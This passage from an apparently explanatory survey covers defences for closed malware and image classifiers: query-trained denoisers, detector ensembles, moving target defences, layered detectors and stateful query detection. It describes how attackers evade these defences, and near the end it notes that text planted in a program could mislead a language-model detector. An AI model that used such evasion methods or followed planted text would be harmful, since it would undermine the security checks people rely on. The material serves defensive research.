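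Later versions replace the denoiser with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) warns that removing the noise in several steps is slow and lets errors build up, so the cleaned image can differ substantially from the original.

### Can one component protect many models?

Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, set out three requirements for a defence that works with any model:

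- It is unintrusive, meaning that it leaves the protected model's weights and structure alone.
- It is transferable, meaning that the same component protects several models about equally well without modification.
- It is black-box compatible, meaning that it needs nothing from the model except its output.

Their own defence is an autoencoder placed in front of the classifier. Earlier defences of this kind had failed once attackers targeted the cleaning network and the classifier together. One of them, MagNet, then lost to 99% of attacks on handwritten digits and all attacks on CIFAR-10. Vaishnavi and colleagues therefore used adversarial training on the whole chain, but changed only the autoencoder's weights. If G is the autoencoder and F the classifier, they minimise over G the loss

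max_δ L( F(G(x + δ)), y ),

where δ is now the attacker's change rather than random noise.

With one autoencoder trained in front of them, three CIFAR-10 classifiers correctly classified 45%, 43% and 45% of images under attack. Adversarial training of each classifier separately gave 46%, 40% and 36%. A component outside the model can therefore match adversarial training, but this one was trained using the gradients of all three classifiers.

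The third requirement was much harder to meet. Vaishnavi and colleagues took an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits and placed it in front of a classifier it had not trained with. The classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 29%, even without an attack. The autoencoder's output no longer looked like digits and apparently suited only the classifiers used in training. When they added a loss that rewards output resembling the original image, accuracy was 98% without an attack and 85% under attack. On pictures of clothing, accuracy under attack reached 50%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 90% to 74%. On CIFAR-10, the protection did not transfer at all.

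Salman and colleagues similarly found that denoisers trained only with the stability loss needed many surrogates to transfer well, but one surrogate was enough if training had started with the squared-difference loss. Keeping a component's output close to the original input seems to make it transferable.

Vaishnavi and colleagues suggested that a defender could avoid transfer by estimating the closed model's gradients from queries. Attackers already estimated gradients this way, and three years later Zhang and colleagues developed the method into a defence. They also started from denoised smoothing and used the sum of its two losses as their objective.

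### Estimating a gradient from pairs of queries

Let z = D(x + δ) be an image cleaned by the denoiser D, and let ℓ(z) be its stability loss. Changing one of D's weights changes z, which changes the loss. The defender built D and can compute exactly how its weights affect z. The effect of z on the loss depends on the closed classifier, so the defender needs queries only to get the gradient of ℓ with respect to z.

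To estimate it, the defender picks a random direction u of length 1, submits both z and z + μu for some small step μ, and compares the losses. With q directions, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/q) Σ d · [ℓ(z + μuᵢ) − ℓ(z)]/μ · uᵢ,

where d is the number of values in z. The classifier's answer for z itself serves for every pair. Zhang and colleagues used μ = 0.005 for pixels that range from 0 to 1. Because the method uses only the values of a function and not its derivatives, its name is zeroth-order optimisation.

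Each pair measures how steeply the loss rises in one direction and reveals nothing about the others. A short calculation shows how much this matters. For a small μ, the difference divided by μ is nearly g·u, where g is the true gradient, so the estimate from a single pair is d(g·u)u. Since u is equally likely to point anywhere, (g·u)² averages ‖g‖²/d. The estimate is right on average, but its average squared length is

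d² · ‖g‖²/d = d‖g‖².

Subtracting the squared length of the average, ‖g‖², leaves a variance of (d − 1)‖g‖². Averaging over q independent directions divides the variance by q, so it is about d/q times the squared length of the gradient.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. With q = 192 directions, d/q is 16, and the typical error is four times as long as the gradient. Errors partly cancel over many training steps, but they slow training and can prevent it from finding a good denoiser.

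The defender could instead change one value of z at a time. This takes d queries and gives the gradient with a small error due to the size of the change. For CIFAR-10, it would take 3,072 queries per image at every step.

### Making the input smaller

Zhang and colleagues reduce d by inserting an autoencoder between the denoiser and the classifier. Its encoder compresses the cleaned image from 3,072 numbers to 192, and its decoder turns those back into an image that the classifier can read. They first train the autoencoder to reproduce ordinary images, which takes no queries. They then freeze the decoder and treat it as part of the closed model, so that the function to query becomes

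f′(z) = f(Dec(z)),

where z now has only 192 values. The denoiser and the encoder continue to learn. Testing all 192 values one at a time is now affordable.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. Every query-based version used 192 queries per gradient estimate. A radius of 0.25, or about 64/255, lets an attacker change every colour value in the image by roughly one brightness level out of 255.

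| How the denoiser learned | Autoencoder | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | no | 71.80% | 51.74% | 30.22% |
| Queries in random directions | no | 44.81% | 19.16% | 5.06% |
| Queries in random directions | yes | 63.13% | 45.69% | 27.84% |
| Queries one value at a time | yes | 72.23% | 54.87% | 35.50% |
| Exact gradients | yes | 75.97% | 59.12% | 38.50% |

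Replacing exact gradients with queries lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 30.22% to 5.06%, too low for the direct method to be useful. In the main result, accuracy at radius 0.25 rose from 19.16% to 45.69% with the autoencoder alone, and testing one value at a time added about nine points, bringing it to 54.87%.

The full method did better than exact gradients without an autoencoder, but the autoencoder also helped when the gradients were exact, so this doesn't show that queries are better than gradients. Zhang and colleagues think the autoencoder smooths the classifier further. The last two rows give a fairer comparison, in which results were three to four percentage points lower without the weights.

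The method doesn't need access to the weights, but it needs a very large number of queries. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass at 192 queries per image takes about 9.6 million queries, and the 600 passes that Zhang and colleagues made would take nearly six billion. Each pass took about 29 minutes on their own graphics card, compared with one minute for exact gradients, so the full training took about 12 days even though the images are very small. Starting from a denoiser already trained to remove noise, which might have saved queries, lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.25 to 42.61%, apparently because the training got stuck in a poor solution.

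### Larger images and later methods

The autoencoder helps less with larger images. Zhang and colleagues also used photographs from ten groups of ImageNet classes, compressing each one from 150,528 values to 1,152. Even with exact gradients, the compression lowered ordinary accuracy from 89.33% to 71.07%. Training from queries instead lowered it further, to 63.60%. Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was then 52.80%, compared with 81.67% for exact gradients without compression. One pass through the 38,472 training images took about 44 million queries.

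Two later methods try to avoid this loss of detail. Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, use a denoiser with extra connections that carry fine detail past its compressed layers. In their CIFAR-10 tests at radius 0.25, it reached 58.92% without an autoencoder, compared with 18.12% for the older denoiser. With an autoencoder it reached 61.32%. They attribute the gain to more stable gradient estimates, which had about a third of the variance they measured with the older denoiser.

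Some of the figures are hard to explain, however. At radius 0.75, the version with an autoencoder certified 30.23% of images when it learned from 20 queries per estimate, but only 23.21% with 192. More queries should not make the training worse, so differences of several percentage points may reflect chance variation between training runs. The gain over the older denoiser is too large to be explained by chance variation.

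*DeepZero* (2023) drops the autoencoder. It trains a network by changing one weight at a time and measuring the effect on the loss. To save queries, it tests only some of the weights and varies the selection during training. On the ImageNet subset, with the same 1,152 queries per estimate as Zhang and colleagues, it reached 76.61% at radius 0.25, only five points below the result with exact gradients. Most of the earlier drop on large images therefore came from the autoencoder's compression rather than from a lack of access to the model.

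More recent work on closed models has partly returned to surrogates. In *Adapting in the Dark*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) adapt the inputs of a closed image classifier using a small local model whose gradients they can compute. On a commercial service, their method matched query-based training at a 250th of the cost. But they tested it on images with ordinary damage, and an attacker would look for damage that the local model handles badly.

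### From pictures to programs

A two-megabyte program has about 650 times as many bytes as a CIFAR-10 image has values. With 192 random directions, the typical error in the gradient estimate would be about 100 times as long as the gradient itself. Even matching the direct method that failed on CIFAR-10 would take 125,000 queries per file at each training step. An autoencoder would have to compress the program by more than 10,000 to 1 to reach 192 values, and compressing photographs by 130 to 1 already damaged them seriously.

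A finished product accepts only files. If the defender could submit features instead, size would matter less, because the 2,381 features that Giri and colleagues compute for each program are fewer than the values in a CIFAR-10 image.

The small step μ is also impossible with bytes, because a byte can only become another byte, and neighbouring values may have unrelated meanings. In ordinary PC machine code, for example, the byte 116 can begin an instruction to jump if two values are equal, and 117 an instruction to jump if they are not. Raw-byte networks such as MalConv get around this with what Gibert and colleagues call an embedding layer, which replaces each byte with a list of numbers. Only someone with access to the model's internals can make small changes to those numbers. An outsider can still replace whole bytes and compare scores, but this is a search among separate options and doesn't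 estimate a gradient.

A denoiser's mistakes are also more serious in a program than in an image. If it restored 99% of the bytes in a two-megabyte file correctly, 20,000 would still be wrong, and a few errors in the headers could make the file unreadable. For a dynamic detector, the denoised copy would also have to run and behave as the original would have, which is a far stricter requirement than any that applies to images denoised for a classifier.

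To get a certificate, the denoiser would also have to repair copies that keep only half a percent of their bytes, and no network can recover a program from so little. It could instead learn to recognise from the remaining bytes whether the original was malicious, and produce a file that gets the right verdict from the detector. The denoiser would then be doing the classification, and the defender might as well run it as a second detector.

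Everything above also assumes that the defender sees scores. The methods of Zhang and colleagues and of Verma and colleagues both use the classifier's probabilities. If the detector returns only labels, a small change to a file nearly always leaves the label the same, so the estimated gradient is nearly always zero. The defender could classify many random variants of each file and use the share labelled malicious as a score, but this takes far more queries. If the share is near one half, measuring a difference of one percentage point with a standard error of the same size takes about 5,000 variants on each side of the comparison, or 10,000 queries instead of two.

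Few defenders could make that many queries. MalConv needs 0.013 seconds per file on an ordinary processor, so even the six billion queries of the CIFAR-10 experiment would take more than two years on one machine. A vendor also has reason to refuse them, since a defender who submits millions of slightly altered malicious files looks just like an attacker. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes defending against such attackers by altering the scores that a fixed classifier returns, which would mislead anyone who estimates gradients from them, including a customer trying to train a denoiser.

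Two searches of arXiv, a repository of research papers, found no malware detector with a defence trained from the detector's answers alone. Four more, limited to work from about mid-2024 onwards, found no newer defence of this kind against adversarial examples for any kind of data. The searches did not cover the wider web or news, so they could easily have missed a commercial or unpublished system.

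The closest work in security trains its cleaning component without querying the detector. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection* (2024) puts a diffusion model in front of a network intrusion detector, and notes that developers typically train such purifiers independently of the model they protect. *MalPhase* (2021) trains an autoencoder to recover malware traffic that has been mixed with random traffic from harmless programs. It was meant for computers that run malware and harmless programs at the same time. Its classifier is trained on the autoencoder's output, so it would not fit a closed product. But the autoencoder's training task resembles removing harmless content that an attacker has added, and a defender could set it up without any queries.

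### A component with few settings

*DeepZero* suggests a way to use fewer queries. It changes the weights of the protective component instead of the input, so d is the number of weights and does not depend on file size. A component with very few adjustable weights would therefore need few queries, even for large programs.

Such a component could be a normaliser with, say, 20 settings, such as the smallest unused gap it clears or how much data it cuts off after the end of the program. The defender would collect 1,000 files, some ordinary and some altered by known attacks, and count how many the detector classifies correctly after cleaning. Counting once, then again after changing each setting in turn, would take 21,000 queries per step, or about two million for 100 steps. At MalConv's speed, this is less than eight hours of computing. Yes-or-no labels would be enough, since the share of correct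 verdicts over 1,000 files can change gradually.

None of the researchers above has tested this defence on malware. It would have no certificate and, like any normaliser, would miss alterations that its designer had not thought of.

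## Do several detectors protect better than one?

Training a protective component from a detector's answers can take millions of queries. Combining several detectors takes one query to each of them per file and no training. The defender submits the file x to detectors f₁ to fₖ and applies a rule g to their outputs:

R(x) = g( f₁(x), …, fₖ(x) ).

The rule uses only the detectors' verdicts, so the defender doesn't need access to their trained models. VirusTotal already collects these verdicts, and a company can get a smaller set by running each file through two or three products.

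A group of detectors protects better than its best member only if the members fail on different files, and an attacker can often find files on which they fail together.

### The arithmetic of combining verdicts

Suppose five detectors each miss 20% of adversarial examples, and the defender follows the majority. An adversarial example gets through if at least three detectors miss it. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

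10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058,

or 5.8%. The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which three or four detectors fail. If the detectors instead all miss the same files, every vote is unanimous and 20% of the examples get through, as they would with one detector.

Instead of using majority voting, the defender can flag a file when any detector flags it (veto voting) or pick one detector at random for each file. The table compares the three rules, assuming that each detector flags 1% of benign files.

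| Rule | Missed, independent errors | Missed, identical errors | False positives, independent errors | False positives, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five | 5.8% | 20% | 0.001% | 1% |
| Any of five | 0.03% | 20% | 4.9% | 1% |
| One of five at random | 20% | 20% | 1% | 1% |

Veto voting misses the least malware but includes every detector's false alarms. Its false positive rate can be as high as the sum of the detectors' individual rates, but no higher. Five research models at 1% each could therefore flag nearly 5% of benign files, while five products tuned as strictly as Kaspersky's network would flag at most 5 in 100,000. A customer combining finished products like these would get far fewer false alarms from veto voting than the research on it suggests. However, a strictly tuned detector misses more malware on its own.

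Real detectors share some of their errors, but not all. Suppose 15% of adversarial examples fool all five detectors, and each detector independently misses another 5%, for a total of 20%. A majority vote then misses about 15.2%. Veto voting, or adding five more detectors with the same weakness, would barely lower that rate.

Majority voting can do worse than a single detector. If five detectors each miss 60% of the examples independently, the majority misses 68%, because the detectors that catch an example are usually outvoted.

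### Why do detectors fail on the same files?

Detectors' accidental errors may be independent, but an attacker chooses which files to send, and files that evade one detector tend to evade others. This is probably because detectors often learn from overlapping collections of files, compute similar features, and treat the same common library code as a sign of harmless software. Shared labels may also contribute, since if several developers label their training files using the verdicts of VirusTotal's engines, their models can learn to miss the same malware.

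An attacker can also pick the examples most likely to transfer by testing them on surrogate models and keeping only those that fool several. In the example above, 15% of the files fooled every detector. An attacker who could recognise such files in advance would send only those, and the group would catch almost none.

Adding detectors doesn't necessarily make a group harder to imitate, either. An attacker sees only the group's combined verdict, so a surrogate trained on that verdict learns to imitate the detectors and the voting rule together. The groups of nine models in the 2019 comparison by Rosenberg and colleagues also did badly against the adaptive attacker.

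Detectors that use different kinds of evidence should share fewer weaknesses. Content that never runs can mislead a static detector but leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so an attacker who adds it still has to evade a dynamic detector by other means. Two static detectors from different vendors may be more alike than they appear.

### Deep ensembles for Android

*Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020) was an early test of these ideas on malware. It used an ensemble, a group of models that together produce one answer. The ensemble took a weighted sum of the raw scores from several neural networks and turned it into a verdict. Li and Li trained the networks together on Android apps, each altered by whichever of four white-box attacks most raised the ensemble's error on that app. In a second version, they also trained the networks to differ from one another.

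The table shows the share of 800 altered malicious apps that each detector caught under two of the strongest attacks. "Imitation" makes an app's features resemble those of benign apps, and "mixture" applies several attacks repeatedly and keeps the most effective result. The single network had the same adversarial training as the ensembles.

| Test | Undefended network | Single trained network | Ensemble | Ensemble trained to differ |
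|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, imitation | 10.6% | 80.4% | 83.0% | 77.8% |
| Drebin, mixture | 0% | 63.1% | 36.1% | 51.0% |
| Androzoo, imitation | 0% | 22.9% | 48.9% | 46.3% |
| Androzoo, mixture | 0.6% | 19.1% | 36.5% | 30.1% |
| Drebin, false positives | 0.3% | 3.7% | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| Androzoo, false positives | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 3.7% |

Against the mixture of attacks, the ensemble caught almost twice as many apps as the single network on Androzoo but little more than half as many on Drebin. Most of the improvement over the undefended network on Drebin came from adversarial training, not from combining networks. Li and Li conclude that an ensemble helps when its members are already robust enough and has an unpredictable effect when they are not. This agrees with the arithmetic of majority voting, but their results fit the conclusion only loosely, since the ensemble helped more on the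 collection where the single network was weaker. The comparison is inexact because the single network was not a member of the ensemble.

A customer couldn't build this ensemble because it requires training all the members together. But Li and Li also tested closed products. They altered 800 malicious apps from Drebin to fool their own ensemble, then submitted the original and altered versions to VirusTotal. About 99% of the original apps triggered detections from at least 24 engines, while most of the altered apps triggered fewer than 25. The attack barely affected Kaspersky, ESET-NOD32 and F-Secure, but McAfee, Comodo and Symantec missed many more of the altered apps than the originals.

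No altered app got past every engine, so veto voting would have caught them all. The commercial products therefore failed on different files, at least against this attack. But the test was fairly easy for them, because vendors had had years to write signatures for the old apps in Drebin and the attacker had not tuned the changes to any of the engines. The test also did not measure how many benign apps veto voting would flag.

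### Ensembles against adaptive attackers

In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) asked more directly whether an ensemble is always more robust than a single model. *CARE* is a platform for testing security detectors, with 12 classifiers, 15 attacks and 8 defences. Its five datasets cover malware, the network traffic of malicious apps, network intrusions and spam. Three of the classifiers are ensembles: one of tree-based models, one of neural networks, and one that mixes the two.

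The most detailed results concern network intrusions, so they are only indirect evidence about malware. One attack, which needs only the classifier's labels, succeeded 98% to 99.7% of the time against single tree-based models, 99.7% against the tree ensemble and 96.6% against the mixed ensemble. It succeeded slightly less often against the neural network ensemble (66%) than against single neural networks (68% to 78%).

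A second attack, which estimates gradients from the classifier's scores, shows how a weak model can weaken an ensemble. It succeeded almost every time against a single decision tree, 14% of the time against a random forest, 22% against boosted trees, and 51% against an ensemble of all three. The random forest alone was therefore a better defense than the ensemble, at least against this attack.

Zhang and colleagues then let the attacker combine two attacks and adjust the weight of each to whatever worked best against the defence. This succeeded against the ensembles more than half the time on every dataset they tried, and did about 15% better than weighting both attacks equally. They conclude that an ensemble cannot guarantee robustness. They propose adversarial training on a carefully weighted mixture of attacks, which is impossible for a defender who cannot retrain the members.

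These attacks made only limited changes to the features, so the success rates may not carry over to real malware. The more useful lesson for a customer is that adding a detector can weaken a group's protection under majority or averaging rules. Under veto voting, another detector can add false alarms but not new misses.

### StratDef: varying which model answers

A moving target defence keeps several models and varies which of them answers. The hope is that an attacker cannot tune a file to a model without knowing which one will judge it. Rashid and Such (2022), in *StratDef*, designed such a defence for malware detectors. It works in five steps:

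1. Train many candidate models from different families: decision trees, random forests, support vector machines (which separate two classes with a boundary as far as possible from both) and neural networks. Some get adversarial training of varying amounts.
2. Test every candidate on mixtures of ordinary files and adversarial examples, from mostly ordinary to entirely adversarial.
3. Give each candidate a score at each level of attack. Rashid and Such add its accuracy, F1 score and AUC, then subtract its false positive rate and the share of malware it misses.
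4. Keep either the five candidates with the highest scores or the best one from each family.
5. Give each remaining model a probability, and draw one model at random for each new file.

The simplest way to set the probabilities is to rank the models from worst to best and use

pᵢ = rᵢ / (r₁ + … + rₙ),

where rᵢ is the rank of model i and the worst model has rank 1. With four models, the probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Another version treats the choice as a game in which the defender commits to a set of probabilities and the attacker responds with the most damaging attack.

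If a share eᵢ of a set of adversarial examples evades model i, the average evasion rate under random choice is

p₁e₁ + … + pₙeₙ.

When the defender picks a model at random, the evasion rate is a weighted average of the models' rates, so it can never be lower than the best model's rate on the same examples. Random choice helps only by making it harder to produce examples that work. With five equally likely models, a file tuned to one of them gets through 20% of the time if it fools none of the others, and every time if it fools them all. Random choice therefore depends as much as voting does on attacks failing to transfer between models.

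Rashid and Such tested StratDef on Drebin and on SLEIPNIR, a collection of Windows programs. The attacker knew the training data and the features but not the models. In the hardest test, where every file was an adversarial example from the strongest attacker, StratDef caught up to 52.6% on Drebin, while majority voting with the same models caught at most 30%. Voting probably did worse partly because most of the models missed many of the examples and outvoted those that caught them. StratDef draws models at random, with higher probabilities for the better ones, so it sometimes uses one of those instead. On SLEIPNIR, where the attacker could add features but not remove any, the best version of StratDef caught every adversarial example.

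The advantage over ordinary adversarial training was small, since the best single models also caught just over half of the examples on Drebin when given enough of this training. StratDef was faster than voting because it runs only one model per file.

A customer who sees only the verdicts of closed products could still choose among them at random, and could estimate the scores by testing each product on known files. But the customer could not produce the adversarially trained candidates, and the scores would go out of date whenever a vendor updated its product. The main benefit of random choice is that it saves scanning time, but it wastes information if the customer already runs every product on every file.

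Choosing a model at random for each scan is also vulnerable to repeated attempts. If a file fools two of five equally likely models, it has a 40% chance of getting through on one attempt and a 92% chance of getting through at least once in five. Veto voting would block the file every time, because the other three models would flag it.

### How well do moving target defences work?

Rashid and Such later compared StratDef with three similar defences in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*. DeepMTD and Morphence keep altered copies of one neural network and replace them from time to time, and MTDeep chooses among its models by solving a game. The comparison also included majority voting, veto voting and one adversarially trained network. The attacker could see only the verdicts and did not know there was more than one model.

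In the first test, the attacker trained surrogate models on those verdicts, then used examples that fooled the surrogates against the real detectors. The highest evasion rates were 96.3% on Drebin, 96.1% on Androzoo and 42.3% on SLEIPNIR. The averages across all the defences and several versions of the attack were 56%, 50.3% and 12.9%. These rates count only examples that had already fooled the surrogates, so the share of all malicious files that evaded detection would be lower. The attacks also altered lists of features rather than working programs, although Rashid and Such allowed only changes that they judged possible in a real program.

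They give two general reasons for the failures. First, several defences seldom changed the model in use. DeepMTD replaced its models only when the system was idle, MTDeep's calculation always selected the same model, and Morphence changed models only after a set number of queries, which an attacker could discover by watching when the verdicts changed. Second, for every defence except StratDef, an example that got through once also got through on each of 100 attempts. For StratDef, the average was 95 attempts in 100 on Drebin, 53 on SLEIPNIR and 65 on Androzoo.

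The other reason is that the models were too alike. Copies of one neural network share many weaknesses, so it matters little which copy classifies an input. Adding models did not reliably help: DeepMTD used more models than StratDef or Morphence but did worse than both. Combining model families as different as random forests and neural networks seemed to work better.

StratDef did comparatively well in the transfer test, with an evasion rate below 1% on Androzoo. Query attacks, which change each file step by step according to the detector's verdicts, were more successful. Averaged over all the defences, they evaded detection 72% of the time on Drebin, 69% on SLEIPNIR and 90.3% on Androzoo. StratDef limited their evasion rate to about 20% on Drebin, but it often failed when the attacker also knew which features were common in benign files. Rashid and Such designed StratDef themselves, so an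 independent test would give more confidence in its good results.

Veto voting was consistently among the most robust defences, and nothing evaded it on SLEIPNIR in the transfer test. But it also had a high false positive rate, flagging up to 25% of benign apps on Drebin in the *StratDef* experiments. Those experiments combined research models with no strict limit on false alarms, so a group of commercial products would probably raise far fewer.

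Rashid and Such recommend using different families of models, checking that their verdicts vary in practice, and not basing the timing of model changes on the number of queries alone. They also suggest pairing a moving target defence with a stateful one, because changing models does not reveal that an attack is in progress.

### Detectors in sequence

Commercial products commonly arrange their detectors in layers, with cheap checks first and expensive ones last. To study this design openly, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a system called OBELISK. It has three layers:

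- The first compares the file with 236 signatures from public collections and with a list of known harmless Windows files. This takes hundredths of a second.
- The second is a static detector that uses gradient-boosted trees on features designed by engineers. Extracting the features takes about 0.26 seconds.
- The third runs the program in an emulator, a simulated Windows system, and gives the record of its behaviour to a neural network. Emulation takes about 8.1 seconds.

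The standard version stops a file at once if it matches a signature or the static detector flags it as malicious. Every other file goes on to the emulator, except those on the list of harmless files. As in veto voting, one malicious verdict is enough, but the later detectors don't have to run after it.

The shortcut saves little time on benign files, which usually have to pass through all three layers. The standard version took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the alternatives. Benign files made up roughly half of the test set, so a company whose files are nearly all benign would need closer to eight seconds per file, or about three months for a million files on one machine that processes them one at a time.

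### Letting a cheap layer clear files

Ponte and colleagues saved time by letting the static detector clear files as well as condemn them. If p is the probability of malware according to the static detector, the system uses a small number δ to decide:

- If p ≤ δ, the file is benign.
- If p ≥ 1 − δ, the file is malicious.
- Otherwise, the file goes to the emulator.

The 12 tested values of δ lay between 0.0001 and 0.037. A malicious file that the static detector scores at p = 0.02 goes to the emulator when δ is 0.003. When δ is 0.037, the file gets through immediately, so the attacker only has to fool the signatures and the static detector.

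The same filtering can reduce the resources needed for training, because a later layer can be trained on only the files that the earlier layers would pass on. The table compares the four versions.

| Version | Can the static layer clear files? | Files used to train static layer | Reports used to train dynamic layer | Robustness to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 100,212 | 67,611 | Highest overall |
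| OBV1 | Yes | 100,212 | 67,611 | Close to standard at middle values of δ |
| OBV2 | Yes | 79,319 | 67,611 | Below standard, best at middle values of δ |
| OBV3 | Yes | 79,319 | 3,373 to 59,461 | Lowest |

Without an attack, the filtering seems to have almost no downside. OBV3 with the largest δ was the fastest version to train and among the fastest to run, and still detected about 96% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The first three versions took at least 100 hours to train, mostly because of emulation.

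The same fast version did badly under attack. Its dynamic detector was trained on only 3,373 reports and stopped almost nothing that got past the first two layers. A middle value of δ limited the damage. For OBV3, average detection under attack dropped by less than 10% compared with the standard version. A defender who tested only on ordinary malware would have had little reason to avoid the largest δ.

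### Four levels of attacker knowledge

To measure robustness, Ponte and colleagues altered 700 malicious programs by adding content to them, in several ways. They counted a program as evading the system if any of its altered versions did. The attacker had one of four levels of knowledge:

1. Neither the signatures nor the static detector, only a surrogate
2. The signatures
3. The static detector, but not the signatures
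4. Both the signatures and the static detector

As the attacker learned more, a larger share of the examples that worked against the attacker's own target also fooled the full system. The effect was clearest for the signatures, which in the standard version stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them and about 25% when the attacker did.

Signatures stopped so many adversarial examples partly because the attackers had sometimes added content that itself matched a signature. The training figures support this, since signatures matched roughly a quarter of the unaltered malware there, about the same share of attacks they still stopped once the attacker knew them. Most of the additional protection therefore seems to have come from the attacker's mistakes, and it disappeared when the attacker could check for them.

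The results probably overstate how robust the system is. Nobody attacked the dynamic detector directly, because no stable tools for doing so were available. Nobody tuned an attack to the complete system either, because waiting for the emulator at every step would have taken too long. An attacker with more time could do at least as well as the attacks tested.

Failed attacks can also add to the system's workload. Added content makes files larger and slows feature extraction, and files that get past the first two layers force the emulator to run. Ponte and colleagues suggest that an attacker might exploit this to overload the system, but leave this to future work.

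### Building layers from closed products

A customer can build the standard version of OBELISK from closed products, because each layer only has to return a verdict. The first layer can use public signatures, the second a commercial static scanner, and the third a service that runs files in isolation. The faster versions also need the static scanner's score. If the scanner returns only "benign", the customer can't tell whether the score was just below the threshold or close to zero, so every file without a malicious verdict has to go on to the next layer. The customer is therefore limited to the standard version, which is the slowest but also the most robust.

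The customer can't train the dynamic detector on filtered files either, but this matters little because filtering the training data made the system weaker. If the company writes its own signatures and keeps them on its own server, an attacker can't extract them from a copy of the product, which is the same advantage any other private check has.

Checking files first against a list of known harmless ones can save a lot of emulation, as long as the list matches only exact files. No other layer should be able to clear a file on its own unless the customer accepts that fooling that layer may be enough to get malware through. The customer also has to decide what happens when a layer fails, for example because a program crashes the emulator. Ponte and colleagues left such files out of their tests, but a working system has to either block them, which adds false alarms, or let them through, which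 gives attackers a reason to cause crashes.

The same rules would apply to a language model that reads a program's code or the record of its behaviour. The model could run alongside closed products without access to them, and might catch files that they miss. But an attacker could put text in the program to mislead the model, so it would be safer to let the model add flags than overrule another detector's verdict that a file is malicious.

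## Can a service stop an attacker who learns by querying it?

The defences described so far judge each file separately, so an attacker can keep submitting altered versions until one gets through. A stateful defence keeps a record of past queries and checks each new query against it for signs of an attack. In the general formula for an external defence, this record is the extra information h. The defender only has to see the incoming files and control the answers, so a stateful defence can work without scores, extra queries or the model's weights.

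However, the defender must see the attacker's queries. An attacker who buys a product and tests files on their own computer sends nothing to the company they plan to attack. If the model runs entirely on that computer, the vendor may see nothing either. Stateful defences therefore suit services that classify files on a server, such as an online scanner, better than they suit a company protecting its own machines.

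### Why do query attacks leave a trace?

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed what they believed was the first defence of this kind, for image classifiers. They noticed that the queries in an attack resemble one another, because each step changes the image only slightly and an attacker who gets only labels has to test many nearby images to learn which changes help. Ordinary users seldom submit thousands of nearly identical images.

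Their defence has four steps:

1. A neural network converts each incoming image to 256 numbers. Its training gives an image and a rotated or brightened copy of it similar numbers.
2. The service stores these numbers separately for each account.
3. For each new image, the service finds the 50 closest stored images from the same account and averages their distances.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account and clears its record.

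They set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the training images if users submitted them in random order.

Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but they took 14,720 and 325,200 queries on average and triggered 288 and 6,377 detections. This is one detection for every 51 queries, the highest rate possible when the check needs 50 earlier images. Chen and colleagues then tested attackers who disguised the similarity between their queries. The most successful of these attacks worked 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections, so the attacker would have needed about 97 accounts for one adversarial image. To avoid detection on a single account, the attacker could push old queries out of the record by adding unrelated ones. With a record of 10,000 queries, this would have cost about $1,500 at Google's prices at the time, compared with $20 for the cheapest attack on an undefended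 service.

Attacks on malware detectors need far fewer queries. Rashid and Such, who designed the moving target defence StratDef, found that 100 queries or fewer were usually enough. If each account can make about 50 queries before the service cancels it, such an attack needs only two or three accounts. Cancelling accounts is therefore a weak deterrent unless new ones are expensive or hard to open.

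### Blacklight's fingerprints

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, dealt with multiple accounts by comparing each query with queries from all users. Comparing whole pictures is too slow for this, since it took 23 minutes to check one large image against a million others on their server. They replaced each image with a short fingerprint, made as follows:

1. Round the colour values coarsely, so that very small changes disappear.
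2. Take every run of 20 consecutive values and convert it to a number with a one-way hash, a function that nobody can practically reverse. The service mixes in a secret value, so outsiders can't predict the result.
3. Keep the 50 largest numbers as the fingerprint.
4. Flag the image if its fingerprint shares more than a set number of values with any stored fingerprint, for example 25.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which form 3,053 overlapping runs of 20. Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of those runs, or 0.7% of them, so on average it replaces only a third of one value in the fingerprint. Successive attack images usually have nearly the same fingerprint, while the fingerprints of unrelated photographs have almost no values in common.

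Blacklight refuses to answer any query it flags, whichever account sent it. In tests on four image collections, it detected all five attacks, most of them within 2 to 6 queries, and none succeeded. For four of the attacks, it flagged more than 90% of the queries. The account-based defence flagged under 2%, as expected if it clears its record after every detection and then needs 50 more images before the next one.

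Researchers had already used similar fingerprints to find plagiarised source code and related malware, so the method should suit files. Inserting one byte into a program would leave most of its fingerprint unchanged, because the hash of a run of bytes doesn't depend on its position. Large additions are a bigger problem. If an attacker doubles a program's size with different content each time, only about half of each fingerprint's 50 values come from the original program, so two versions would share at most about 25 and might not trigger the check.

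### How does MalProtect combine several signs of attack?

*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) is a stateful defence for malware detection, where attackers can make large changes. It represents each program as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the program calls a particular system function. It keeps the last 10,000 queries from all users and computes six scores, called threat indicators, for each new file.

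| Indicator | What it measures in the new file | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of features that differ from the closest stored query | Average difference between training files |
| 2 | Largest number of features shared with any stored query | Average number shared by training files |
| 3A | Number of features present | Average for training files |
| 3B | Number of features present | Mean plus three standard deviations for stored queries |
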